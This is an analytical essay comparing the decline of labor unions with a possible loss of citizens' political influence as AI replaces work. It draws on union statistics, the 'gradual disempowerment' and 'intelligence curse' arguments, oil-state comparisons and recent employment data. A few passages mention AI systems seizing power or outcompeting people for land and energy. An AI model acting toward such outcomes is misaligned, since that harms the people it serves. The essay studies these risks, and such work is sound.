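# Union decline as a precedent for citizens' political influence when AI replaces work

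## What did unions do in politics, and how far have they declined?

A labor union is a voluntary organization of workers that negotiates with employers over pay and working conditions. This is called collective bargaining, because the union negotiates for a whole workplace, firm or industry instead of each worker negotiating alone. Both sides then sign a collective agreement. Members pay dues, elect officers and can strike if talks fail.

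Unions went into politics because much of what their members wanted, from limits on working hours to the right to organize, needed a law. In many industrial democracies they became one of the main bodies through which people on ordinary incomes dealt with governments. Their membership has since shrunk, and much of that influence has faded. A newer worry is that citizens in general could lose influence if AI comes to do most of the work. How well the comparison holds depends on where the unions' influence came from. Some of it came from organization, including dues, staff, membership lists and the habit of voting together, and some came from employers and governments needing the work. People without jobs could in principle still organize, but they would lose the influence that came from doing needed work.

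### How many workers belong

Union density is the share of employees who belong to a union. Bargaining coverage is the share whose pay or conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are union members.

*A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* (Romero and Whittaker, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces US union density back to the 1880s. It uses a series compiled by the economist Richard Freeman that measures union members as a share of all nonfarm employment. Density averaged 5 percent in the last two decades of the nineteenth century and about 11 percent from 1901 to 1934. It was 12.8 percent in 1935, when Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act and gave most private-sector workers a protected right to organize and bargain. Density peaked at 34.2 percent in 1945 and was still 33.5 percent in 1954, but it fell below 30 percent in 1961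 and to 22.2 percent by 1980. The number of members kept growing along with the workforce until 1979, when it reached about 21 million.

Estimates of the peak US union membership rate differ by source. Mayer (2004), in *Union Membership Trends in the United States*, puts it at 28.3 percent of employed workers, in 1954. No fully consistent long series exists, according to a note to the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019*. The general pattern of a steep rise into the 1940s and a long fall after the 1950s is much more reliable than any single early figure.

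Comparable figures from one household survey begin in 1983. Union density fell from 20.1 percent that year to 10.0 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). (The 2025 figure excludes October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, but one missing month hardly affects a change this large.) The decline was faster at first. Density was 14.9 percent in 1995, according to the Bureau's *Union membership rate in private industry was 6.6 percent in 2014* (2015), so it fell 5.2 percentage points in the first twelve years and 4.9 in the next thirty.

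Nearly all of the decline since the 1980s happened in private firms. The private-sector membership rate fell from 16.8 percent in 1983 (Dunn and Walker 2016, *Union Membership In The United States*) to 5.9 percent in 2025. The public-sector rate was 32.9 percent in 2025, not far below the 35.7 percent that Romero and Whittaker estimate for 1984. Governments now employ 7.3 million union members and private employers 7.4 million, although private employers have more than five times as many workers. So about half of American union members bargain with a government, and many of them can vote for or against the officials they bargain with.

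The share of workers in unions has fallen mostly because employment grew while union membership shrank. Between 1983 and 2025, the number of wage and salary workers rose from 88 million to 147 million, and union membership fell from 17.7 million to 14.7 million. If membership had stayed at its 1983 level, the share would still have dropped to about 12 percent.

Union membership has also declined in other rich countries. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, average union density across the organization's 38 member countries fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 19 percent in 2005 and 15 percent in 2023/24. The 1985 average is less reliable than the later ones because ten of the current member countries, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe, have no data for that year. Collective bargaining coverage fell somewhat less, from 47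 percent to about 34 percent. In much of Europe, employers' associations sign agreements for whole sectors, and these usually cover everyone in the affiliated firms, whether or not they belong to a union. American unions mostly bargain with individual firms, and in 2025 they represented 11.2 percent of workers, only slightly more than the share who were members.

Sweden and Denmark have kept high density, with more than 60 percent of employees in unions, though Kjellberg (2024) finds that density has fallen since 2000 by 13 percentage points in Sweden and six in Denmark. Both countries have a Ghent system, in which unions run unemployment insurance or are closely tied to it, giving workers a reason to join. The OECD finds density near or above half only in countries with some version of this system and in Norway. Private insurance funds that don't require union membership have been weakening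 this incentive. Kjellberg (2025) finds that employers also help sustain membership. Nordic firms are themselves highly organized in employers' associations and have dealt with unions under standing "basic agreements", in Denmark since 1899 and in Sweden since 1938, so in large parts of the labor market they are not hostile to union membership.

The Ghent system also gives people a motive to stay in the union after they lose a job, which American unions mostly don't offer. According to *What Can Labor Orgs Do for US Workers When They Can't Do What Unions Used to Do* (2013), US unions see themselves as bargaining agents for workers in firms that recognize them, and most make little effort to keep serving someone who leaves such a firm. Their organization depends on employment, whereas that of Nordic unions depends on it only partly.

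### Three sources of power

Union density measures membership, which is only one of the things that can make workers powerful. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) traces how labor scholars came to distinguish several sources of workers' power. Walter Korpi, a sociologist in Sweden, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the politics of European welfare states was a democratic form of class struggle, in which workers drew strength from their unions and parties. The American sociologists Erik Olin Wright (2000) and Beverly Silver (2003) then separated the power workers have through their place in the economy from the power they gain by organizing collectively. Later researchers, several of them German, added institutions as a further source.

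Economic leverage, which scholars call structural power, is the power a group has because others need what it can withhold, chiefly its work. Wright (2015), in *Understanding Class*, describes it as power that "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system", and workers can have it without a union. Silver divides it into two forms. One comes from workers' position in production. A few people on an assembly line can halt a whole factory, and a stoppage at a port disrupts work far beyond it. The other comes from the labor market, when skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or workers have another income to live on. Both forms depend on employers needing the work, so an independent income makes it easier to refuse work but gives workers no leverage if nobody wants that work done.

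Organizational power, which scholars call associational power, is the power a group has because its members pool money, information, votes and effort. Researchers usually measure it by membership, though Schmalz and colleagues also count a union's funds and staff, how well it runs, how much members trust one another, and whether they will act as well as pay dues. They argue that organization can make up for missing leverage but not fully replace it. If they are right, that answers much of the question of how much political influence citizens would have in a world without work. But the claim rests on theory and on case studies of unions, nearly all of which had at least some work to withhold.

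Institutional rights are influence fixed in law or custom. They include bargaining rights and seats on public boards and on works councils, which represent a firm's employees in dealings with its management. Schmalz and colleagues call this a secondary form of power, because workers usually won such rights in earlier conflicts through their leverage and organization. The rights can stay in force for a time after that leverage and organization have gone. They also restrict what unions can do, and legislatures can rewrite them. In 1947, twelve years after the National Labor Relations Act, Congress allowed states to pass right-to-work laws, which bar contracts requiring workers to pay a union that represents them.

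The borders between these categories are disputed. Wright counts works councils and workers' seats on company boards as associational power, whereas Meardi, in *Understanding power resources in labour relations*, counts works councils as institutional power. Legal rights seem better kept separate when asking which kinds of power last, because a council required by law may survive a drop in membership that would ruin a voluntary body. Schmalz and colleagues add a fourth category, societal power, which covers allies and public sympathy. It is closest to organizational power, because a group needs some organization to use either. Meardi attributes a more radical objection to Nowak (2025), that all of workers' power is ultimately structural, which would make the division an illusion. Whether this is right depends partly on whether groups with organization but no leverage ever get their way.

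### The channels of influence

Unions have used at least seven channels to influence politics. The table gives the source of power that each one draws on most directly.

| Channel | How it works | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and the threat of them | Members stop work, or let it be known that they might, until an employer or a government gives way | Economic leverage, with enough organization to hold the strike together |
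| Campaign money | The union gives to candidates and parties, or pays for its own advertising | Organizational power |
| Turnout | Staff and volunteers call on members and their neighbors and get them to the polls | Organizational power |
| Information for members | The union tells members how their legislators voted and what a bill would do to them | Organizational power |
| Recruitment of candidates | The union trains people from its ranks and backs them for office, sometimes through an allied workers' party | Organizational power |
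| Lobbying | Officers and paid specialists press legislators and officials over the wording of laws and rules | Organizational power, often with leverage or a legal right to consultation behind it |
| Seats on public bodies | Union nominees sit beside employers and officials on boards that advise on policy or carry it out | Institutional rights |

Most strikes are economic, meaning that they target an employer over a contract. A political strike targets a government, and it works by making the country harder to run or a policy harder to keep. Governments may also take notice of an economic strike if it stops trains or closes schools. The threat of a strike may be enough to win concessions, which makes this kind of influence hard to observe, because strike records don't show when a minister gave ground early to avoid one.

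Many European countries have had tripartite public bodies, in which unions, employers and the government discuss wages or social policy. A union has an institutional right to its seat and can keep it even with few members, but the seat's value may depend on whether the other parties keep taking part. Schmalz and colleagues note that governments and employers can withdraw rather easily, more easily than anyone can abolish a constitutional freedom to form unions.

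Of the activities in the table, only the strike directly requires economic leverage, and an association of pensioners or tenants could build everything that the four channels closest to elections need. This is encouraging for people who have no work to withhold, but the table shows only where each activity gets its power when it is used, not what paid for it.

A union's political organizing depends partly on its leverage over employers. To canvass voters door to door before an election, a union needs names, addresses, volunteers and a budget. The budget comes from dues, which members pay out of their wages. Full-time union members in the United States had median earnings of $1,404 a week in 2025. If a union charged 1 percent of earnings, a member at the median would pay about $730 a year, and ten thousand such members would bring in $7.3 million, some of it available for politics. Members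 pay in part because they value the union's contract, which the employer signed years before the canvass, in part because a strike would have been expensive.

Workers also need money to use their leverage. Even those with a great deal of it have to pay rent during a strike, and the strike fund, which is pooled dues, determines how many weeks they can hold out. Without a fund, the employer can wait until they can no longer afford to strike.

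### Why the two are hard to separate

Unions' organization and leverage mostly declined together, so it is hard to tell from the timing which of the two their political influence followed. Schmalz and colleagues date the weakening of American and most European unions from the 1970s, and attribute it to leverage lost as firms moved plants abroad and unemployment rose. They see the decline most clearly in membership, which reduced unions' funds as it fell. *What Can Labor Orgs Do for US Workers When They Can't Do What Unions Used to Do* lists management opposition to organizing, economic conditions that cut bargaining power, and a political deadlock over labor law, all in the same decades. But the share of American workers in unions was already slipping in the late 1950s, well before the 1970s, so some of the organizational loss probably had causes other than lost leverage.

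Wright observes that structural power may also influence associational power, and workers who can win something by acting together have more reason to join a union. He adds that employers fight unions less where dealing with them brings benefits such as better training or cooperation over new technology. Employers who no longer need workers would lose that reason to hold back.

American railroads and airlines pose the same problem of separating causes on a small scale. In 2022 their union density was 40.7 percent, against 5.7 percent in the rest of the private sector. Their workers have strong leverage because they can stop freight and travel within hours. They also bargain under a separate law, which has covered railroads since 1926 and airlines since 1936. If these workers turned out to have unusual influence in Congress, the facts above would not show whether it came from their leverage,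 their high density or their separate law.

A simple comparison of union density with political influence, across years or countries, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to people whose work nobody needs. A strong relationship would fit the view that they could regain influence by organizing, but it would fit equally well with the view that organizing only ever worked because the members were needed. More useful evidence has to come from cases where either workers' organization or employers' need for them changed while the other stayed roughly the same. A right-to-work law can cut a union's income while employers still need the same workers. A new robot or a surge in imports reduces the need for workers but leaves the union's income roughly intact, at least until the people displaced stop paying their dues.

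## Why might citizens lose influence if AI does their work?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose political influence because AI does their work. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the step-by-step loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This process could go on even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It is also slower than the sudden events discussed in much writing about catastrophic risk from AI, such as a system seizing power or someone using one to build a weapon.

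### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve ordinary people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will, for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because economies and governments can't run without human work and cooperation. This second kind of influence is close to economic leverage but wider, since it includes taxes, military service and everyday obedience to the law, and nobody has to threaten to withhold anything. For example, a government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools even if no parent has demanded them.

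People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. Labor income has been about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that others need.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for resources such as taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and willing conscripts had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else takes power.

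Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave them little other work to move to. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it uses. Firms that kept people in jobs an AI could do would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries, so AI could replace people even if nobody intended it.

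Taxes show how the incentive to look after people would weaken. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labor taxes as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how far the taxable labor base shrinks under taxation. If ε is 1, for illustration, the ceiling is 37.5 percent of GDP when labor receives 60 percent of income, and about 9 percent when labor receives 10 percent. In the second case, a government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere. If it did so by taxing AI companies, its revenue would depend much less on whether its citizens were healthy or educated.

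Formal rights could survive all of these changes. In the milder version of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, elections continue and people may even be richer than they are today. But politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens find government harder to understand or challenge. Protests become less effective as governments get better at predicting them and need the protesters less. Governments also risk less by cutting back civil liberties, because people who contribute little can't do much damage by withdrawing their cooperation. In the severe version, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

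Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on them for revenue, which would give it economic leverage over them. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

The link between being needed and having rights is the weakest part of this argument. Slave owners and feudal lords depended on other people's labor and got it by force. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work, and that ability has usually come from law or organization. So depending on its people isn't enough to make a government responsive to them. The argument requires instead that responsiveness can't last without dependence. That is hard to check because, as Kulveit and colleagues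 note, nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human participation.

### The comparison with oil states

The nearest real examples are states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income is rent from a natural resource instead of tax on what their people produce. Drago and Laine (2025) base their version of the argument on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organizations have reason to care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt.

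An oil state has less financial reason to spend on its people, and many such states spend little on them. Economists call the poor results the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same loss of incentive in a country whose income comes from AI. Drago and Laine expect it to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, but AI and robots could eventually do those jobs too.

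The examples in *The Intelligence Curse* are more mixed than this suggests. It reports that oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and that mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. On these figures, Norway and Congo rely on natural resources to nearly the same degree. Yet Norway is one of the world's wealthiest countries, while nearly three in four Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

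Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better-matched pair. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's drop in child mortality is hard to reconcile with the claim by Irwin and colleagues that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

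Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. A ruler who fears revolt has a reason to spend money on the population, and Eibl and Hertog find that this happened in most of the Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people in a state that got its income from AI. The government could return to repression once the danger had passed, and with good enough surveillance and autonomous drones, it would have little to fear from an uprising.

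For people in established democracies, Norway is the more relevant case. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Roughly half of its employees belong to unions, so organized labor may also be part of the explanation. But about 70 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the economy still runs on human work, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government can do without its people.

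Scholars also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Michael Ross argues that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general harmful effect.

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The same reader found the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will stop improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. If AI keeps improving past that point, the result could be worse than a loss of influence.

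AI also differs from oil economically. An oilfield earns a rent because nobody can make another one, but AI companies can imitate each other. If enough of them sell similar systems, competition could push prices down toward cost and pass most of the gains to customers, leaving smaller profits for a government to live on. Drago and Laine expect the opposite, because advanced AI takes immense capital to build and a few companies and states will probably control it. How well the oil comparison fits therefore depends a good deal on how concentrated the AI industry becomes.

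### Would votes still count?

The main objection to both works is that the right to vote doesn't depend on what a person produces. An engineer and someone who has never had a job each have one vote, and pensioners in many democracies have kept a great deal of influence after they stopped working. If AI put most people out of work, they would be a majority with a strong shared interest in redistribution, and a party that ignored them should lose. Drago and Laine accept part of this. They count votes among the reasons powerful organizations care about people, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

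American politics in 2026 gives the objection some support. Ben Casselman of the New York Times, whose article appears in UDN's *紐時賞析／AI搶工作？*, wrote that the November midterm elections showed widespread public hostility to AI, especially data centers. Technology shares plunged two days after the vote, then recovered part of the loss the next day. Casselman attributed the fall to investors' concern that a public backlash could slow the construction of data centers. But most of those voters lived in households that still depended on work, so we can't tell from this episode whether their votes would count for as much once employers no longer needed them.

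Voters also have to organize before they can change much. A single voter can't put a new issue on the agenda or find a candidate to run on it. Unions did this for many workers, using dues paid from wages. People living on a public income could pay dues too, but the government they wanted to influence would set the size of that income.

Voters also need information. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to write and interpret more of the law and supply more of the news, so citizens might need AI to judge decisions that AI had shaped. Unions dealt with a simpler version of this problem by telling members how their legislators had voted. An association of people without jobs could do the same if it had AI tools it could trust.

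If AI does citizens' work, their power to enforce election results would be hard to replace. An election removes a government only if officials, judges, police and soldiers act on the result. If they don't, the public's last resort is to stop cooperating. Workers in some countries even went on strike to win the vote. A government with automated police and an automated army would need far fewer people's agreement to ignore an election, and a population without jobs couldn't respond by shutting down the economy.

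Enforcement becomes a severe problem only when AI has replaced soldiers and officials as well as accountants and drivers, which may not happen at the same time. If people still staffed the courts, the police and the army after most private jobs had gone, an elected majority should still be able to tax AI companies and make them pay. The objection that citizens could still vote is therefore strongest in the early stages of displacement and much weaker once AI does everything.

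### How AI displacement would differ from the decline of unions

As unions declined, workers lost much of their organization, but employers and governments still needed workers. AI could remove that need. The table compares union decline with AI replacing work, and its last column gives a rough judgment of how each difference would affect people's influence.

| | When unions declined | If AI displaces most work | Compared with union decline |
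|---|---|---|---|
| Need for people's work | Most workers stayed in jobs, and total employment grew | Employers need few people | Worse |
| Taxes | Workers outside unions went on paying them | Governments rely more on taxing AI companies and other capital | Worse |
| Whose position weakens | Mostly workers in private firms | Professionals and officials as well | Could go either way |
| Speed | US union density took about 42 years to halve | Possibly much faster | Could go either way |
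| Strikes | A strike could still stop production | AI could keep a firm running | Worse |
| Cost of organizing | Unions needed paid staff and many volunteers | AI could do part of the staff's work | Possibly better |

Union decline is probably a mild precedent for AI replacing work, because workers lost only part of what gave them influence. Someone who moved from a union job to a non-union one still had an employer who would lose something if she quit, and she still paid taxes the government wanted. If workers lost influence even then, people who also lost their jobs would presumably lose more.

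Union decline mostly spared professional workers. The lawyers, managers, journalists and civil servants who draft laws, report on them and carry them out kept their positions. AI may take over such work early, since current systems are good at applying knowledge that is already written down. Governments would then depend less on a group whose cooperation they have always needed. But the change could also produce a wider coalition than unions did. American unions never enrolled much more than a third of workers, and other voters could think a union's gains left them worse off. With AI, nearly everyone who lives on a salary or a wage would have an interest in what replaced that income.

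A faster change might be easier to resist. When union density falls by a fraction of a percentage point a year, members have no obvious reason to act in any particular year. A sudden wave of displacement would be hard to ignore, and people could respond while employers and governments still needed many of them. But building an organization that people trust takes years, and a fast enough change could be over before anyone had built one. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, with rapid shifts in particular occupations. If he is right, displaced workers in one occupation may look to everyone else like a small group with a local problem, much as steelworkers once did.

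Strikes would lose force even for people who kept their jobs. Employers have long hired replacements during strikes, but they must recruit and train them, and some people refuse to cross a picket line. If AI already does part of a job, the employer may be able to run more copies of the AI on the day the strike begins. People who do physical work, or whose presence the law requires, would probably keep their leverage longer than people who work at a screen.

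AI could make it cheaper for citizens to organize. Union staff spend much of their time reading bills, explaining them to members, keeping lists and answering questions, and AI can help with all of these. A group with almost no money might do work that used to require an office. How much this would help is uncertain, because companies and governments would have the same tools, and legislators may stop paying attention to messages that take no effort to send. Help with staff work also can't create trust among members or make them willing to act.

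### How much work has AI displaced so far?

AI has displaced too little work to test any of these predictions about politics. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the most closely watched evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how easily language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could automate their tasks. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group, so they find no sign of job loss across the economy.

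Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. It has widened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and layoffs contributed little. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better.

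Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before ChatGPT. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample does. Their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on technical choices.

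Other economists blame remote work for the fall in hiring of beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analyzes 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. Considered alone, AI exposure predicts a fall in the hiring of beginners. When the same estimate includes working from home, the effect of working from home remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, reached a similar conclusion. He found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

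This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. The disagreement may be partly about data, since their study follows employment at a fixed set of American firms and the other follows hires and postings in four countries. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed, in response to an earlier version of the payroll study that reported a 16 percent decline.

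Broader measures also give a mixed picture:

- **Mix of occupations.** The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looked for shifts away from the jobs most at risk of automation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* gives its result for the first 33 months after ChatGPT, which was broad stability. An analysis from October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
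- **White-collar jobs.** Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have led one to expect. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.
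- **Announced layoffs.** The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about one for every 700 wage and salary workers, over three and a half years. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026 alone, though its monthly figure swung from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Such counts include cuts that may never happen and miss every job that a firm quietly left unfilled.
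- **Employers' reports.** An OECD survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). Eleven percent had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason.

US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Berger is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer lasting. He instead expects a lot of unpleasant disruption, with falling pay for some workers and new openings for others. If he is right, most people will keep some economic leverage, and the argument for gradual disempowerment through lost work will fail at an early step. The evidence so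 far fits his view, but it mostly covers how firms have already used AI, and AI systems are still improving quickly.

Workers could lose leverage long before AI makes their work unnecessary. Irwin and Brown quote an essay by the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, in which he argues that "tighter job markets give workers options", such as several job offers and a stronger position when they ask for better pay. A long slowdown in hiring would take away some of those options even if no one were laid off. It could also weaken unions, because a graduate whom no firm hires has no workplace union to join and no employer to strike against.

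## What have strikes won in politics?

One way to test whether economic leverage brings political influence is to look at people who had leverage but no vote. In the early 1890s, most workers in Belgium and Sweden couldn't vote, but they dug the coal and ran the factories. If a government gave them the vote after they went on strike, their leverage was probably part of the reason.

### Strikes for the vote

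Only 2.2 percent of Belgium's population could vote in 1892. Parliament was revising the constitution and had to decide how far to extend the right to vote. In April 1893, Catholic and Liberal members together blocked a proposal to give every man over 25 a vote. The Belgian Labour Party responded with a general strike. Coal miners had pressed the party's leaders to call it, and the leaders were surprised when about 200,000 people joined. Security forces killed between 13 and 20 strikers. After six days, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, with extra votes for some men under rules that favored the wealthy. The electorate grew about tenfold.

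Workers held a second general strike in April 1902 against these extra votes, a system known as plural voting. The strike began when miners in the province of Liège walked out on their own. The party was reluctant to act but called an official strike two days later because it feared losing control. The strike was larger than the one in 1893 and violent from the start, and twelve workers and a policeman died. Parliament refused to reopen the question, and the party called off the strike after ten days.

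In Sweden, where only 28 percent of men over 21 could vote, more than 100,000 workers went on strike for three days in May 1902 while parliament debated the franchise. Parliament passed no reform that year but asked the government for a new proposal. Nearly all men gained the vote in 1909, under a Conservative government that combined the change with proportional representation, which limited the seats the Conservatives stood to lose. Later that year, unions lost a month-long general strike of more than 300,000 people against employers.

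The difference between Belgium's successful strike in 1893 and its failed one in 1902 lay more in parliament's position than in the workers' leverage. Miners were at the front of both strikes, the economy still ran on coal in 1902, and the failed strike was the larger one. In 1893, changing the constitution took a two-thirds majority, and the governing Catholic Party held 92 of the 152 seats in the lower house, so it couldn't settle the question alone. Members already had several compromises before them, and the strike made delay more damaging. In 1902, plural voting was the law, and the Catholic majority could keep it by doing nothing.

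The Catholic Party also had more to lose the second time. It had stayed in power after the reform of 1893, partly because a Catholic social movement appealed to many of the new voters. Ending plural voting would have taken away the extra votes that wealthier men held. In the elections of May 1902, a month after the strike, the party won 54 of the 85 seats at stake, so refusing the strikers did it no obvious harm.

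Organization made a difference as well. The Labour Party spent ten months planning a third general strike. In 1913, between 300,000 and 450,000 people stopped work for ten days with little violence, and this time the strikers won a promise of reform. The German invasion of 1914 interrupted the reform, and Belgium did not abolish plural voting until 1919. The four years of war and occupation in between make it hard to say how much the strike contributed.

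American strikes against employers in the early 1880s give a more direct measure of how much organization helps. Workers without a union accounted for about two-fifths of strike activity, so strikes with and without one can be compared. A simple comparison could mislead, because unions might have taken on harder fights. By one estimate, which corrects for this using the locations of local Knights of Labor branches, a union raised strikers' chance of success by 32 percentage points. Organization therefore made a large difference even for people whose work employers needed.

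### Did industrial workers make democracy more likely?

The sociologist Adaner Usmani tested whether leverage usually helps people win political rights, using dozens of countries over much of the modern period. He summarized the results in the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019). He argues that states need revenue, which depends on a healthy economy and therefore on investment. This gives business owners influence over any government, since each of them can decide alone whether to invest. Poor people can disrupt the economy only by withholding work, and they have to do it together. How much damage they can do depends on their industry, their skills, and whether they work in large groups that can easily coordinate.

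Usmani measured this capacity by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, the industries where labor movements were historically strongest. Other things being equal, the quality of a country's democracy tended to rise with that share. A strong landlord class had the opposite effect. Landlords often relied on coercion to keep their workers, and they couldn't move their land abroad if a democracy decided to tax it. The employment share and the strength of landlords were the most consistent predictors in his analysis, though he also found some evidence that education and democratic neighbors helped.

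These findings support the claim that economic leverage produces political influence, but the measure mixes leverage with organization. Miners can cut off fuel, and hundreds of them work in one place, which makes forming a union easier. Usmani treats both as part of the capacity to disrupt. A country could therefore score highly because its workers were hard to do without, easy to organize, or both.

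Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on the social makeup of opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. They compared what happened after movements dominated by different groups, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants. They also compared countries with and without a movement. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to end in democracy, even after allowing for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

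*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), Dahlum and colleagues' summary of their study, reports that movements led by peasants rarely brought democratic reform, even though many had large numbers of supporters. They attribute industrial workers' success mainly to organization, because workers could coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. The study therefore shows that industrial workers had an advantage other protesters lacked, but not how much of that advantage came from their ability to stop production.

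Workers may also have joined protests when a government already looked weak, in which case the government might have fallen without them. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Revolt?*, reports tests meant to account for this and still finds a particularly robust link between workers' campaigns and democracy. These tests reduce the problem but can't rule it out, because nobody can assign protest movements to countries at random.

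*Striking it Free?* (2017) comes closer to separating strength in numbers from other sources of strength. It examines campaigns of civil resistance, which rely mainly on unarmed methods such as strikes and demonstrations. Campaigns in which national trade unions took part were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size had no robust relationship with failure or later democracy.

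The paper gives two reasons why unions might help. Their members belong to networks that the state partly depends on, which gives a campaign leverage. Unions also have strong local branches within a national structure, which helps a campaign survive setbacks. If only the second reason mattered, an association of people without jobs could build the same structure. National unions usually have both advantages, so the study can't separate their effects. But its result on size is a reason to doubt that displaced people would be powerful simply because they are numerous.

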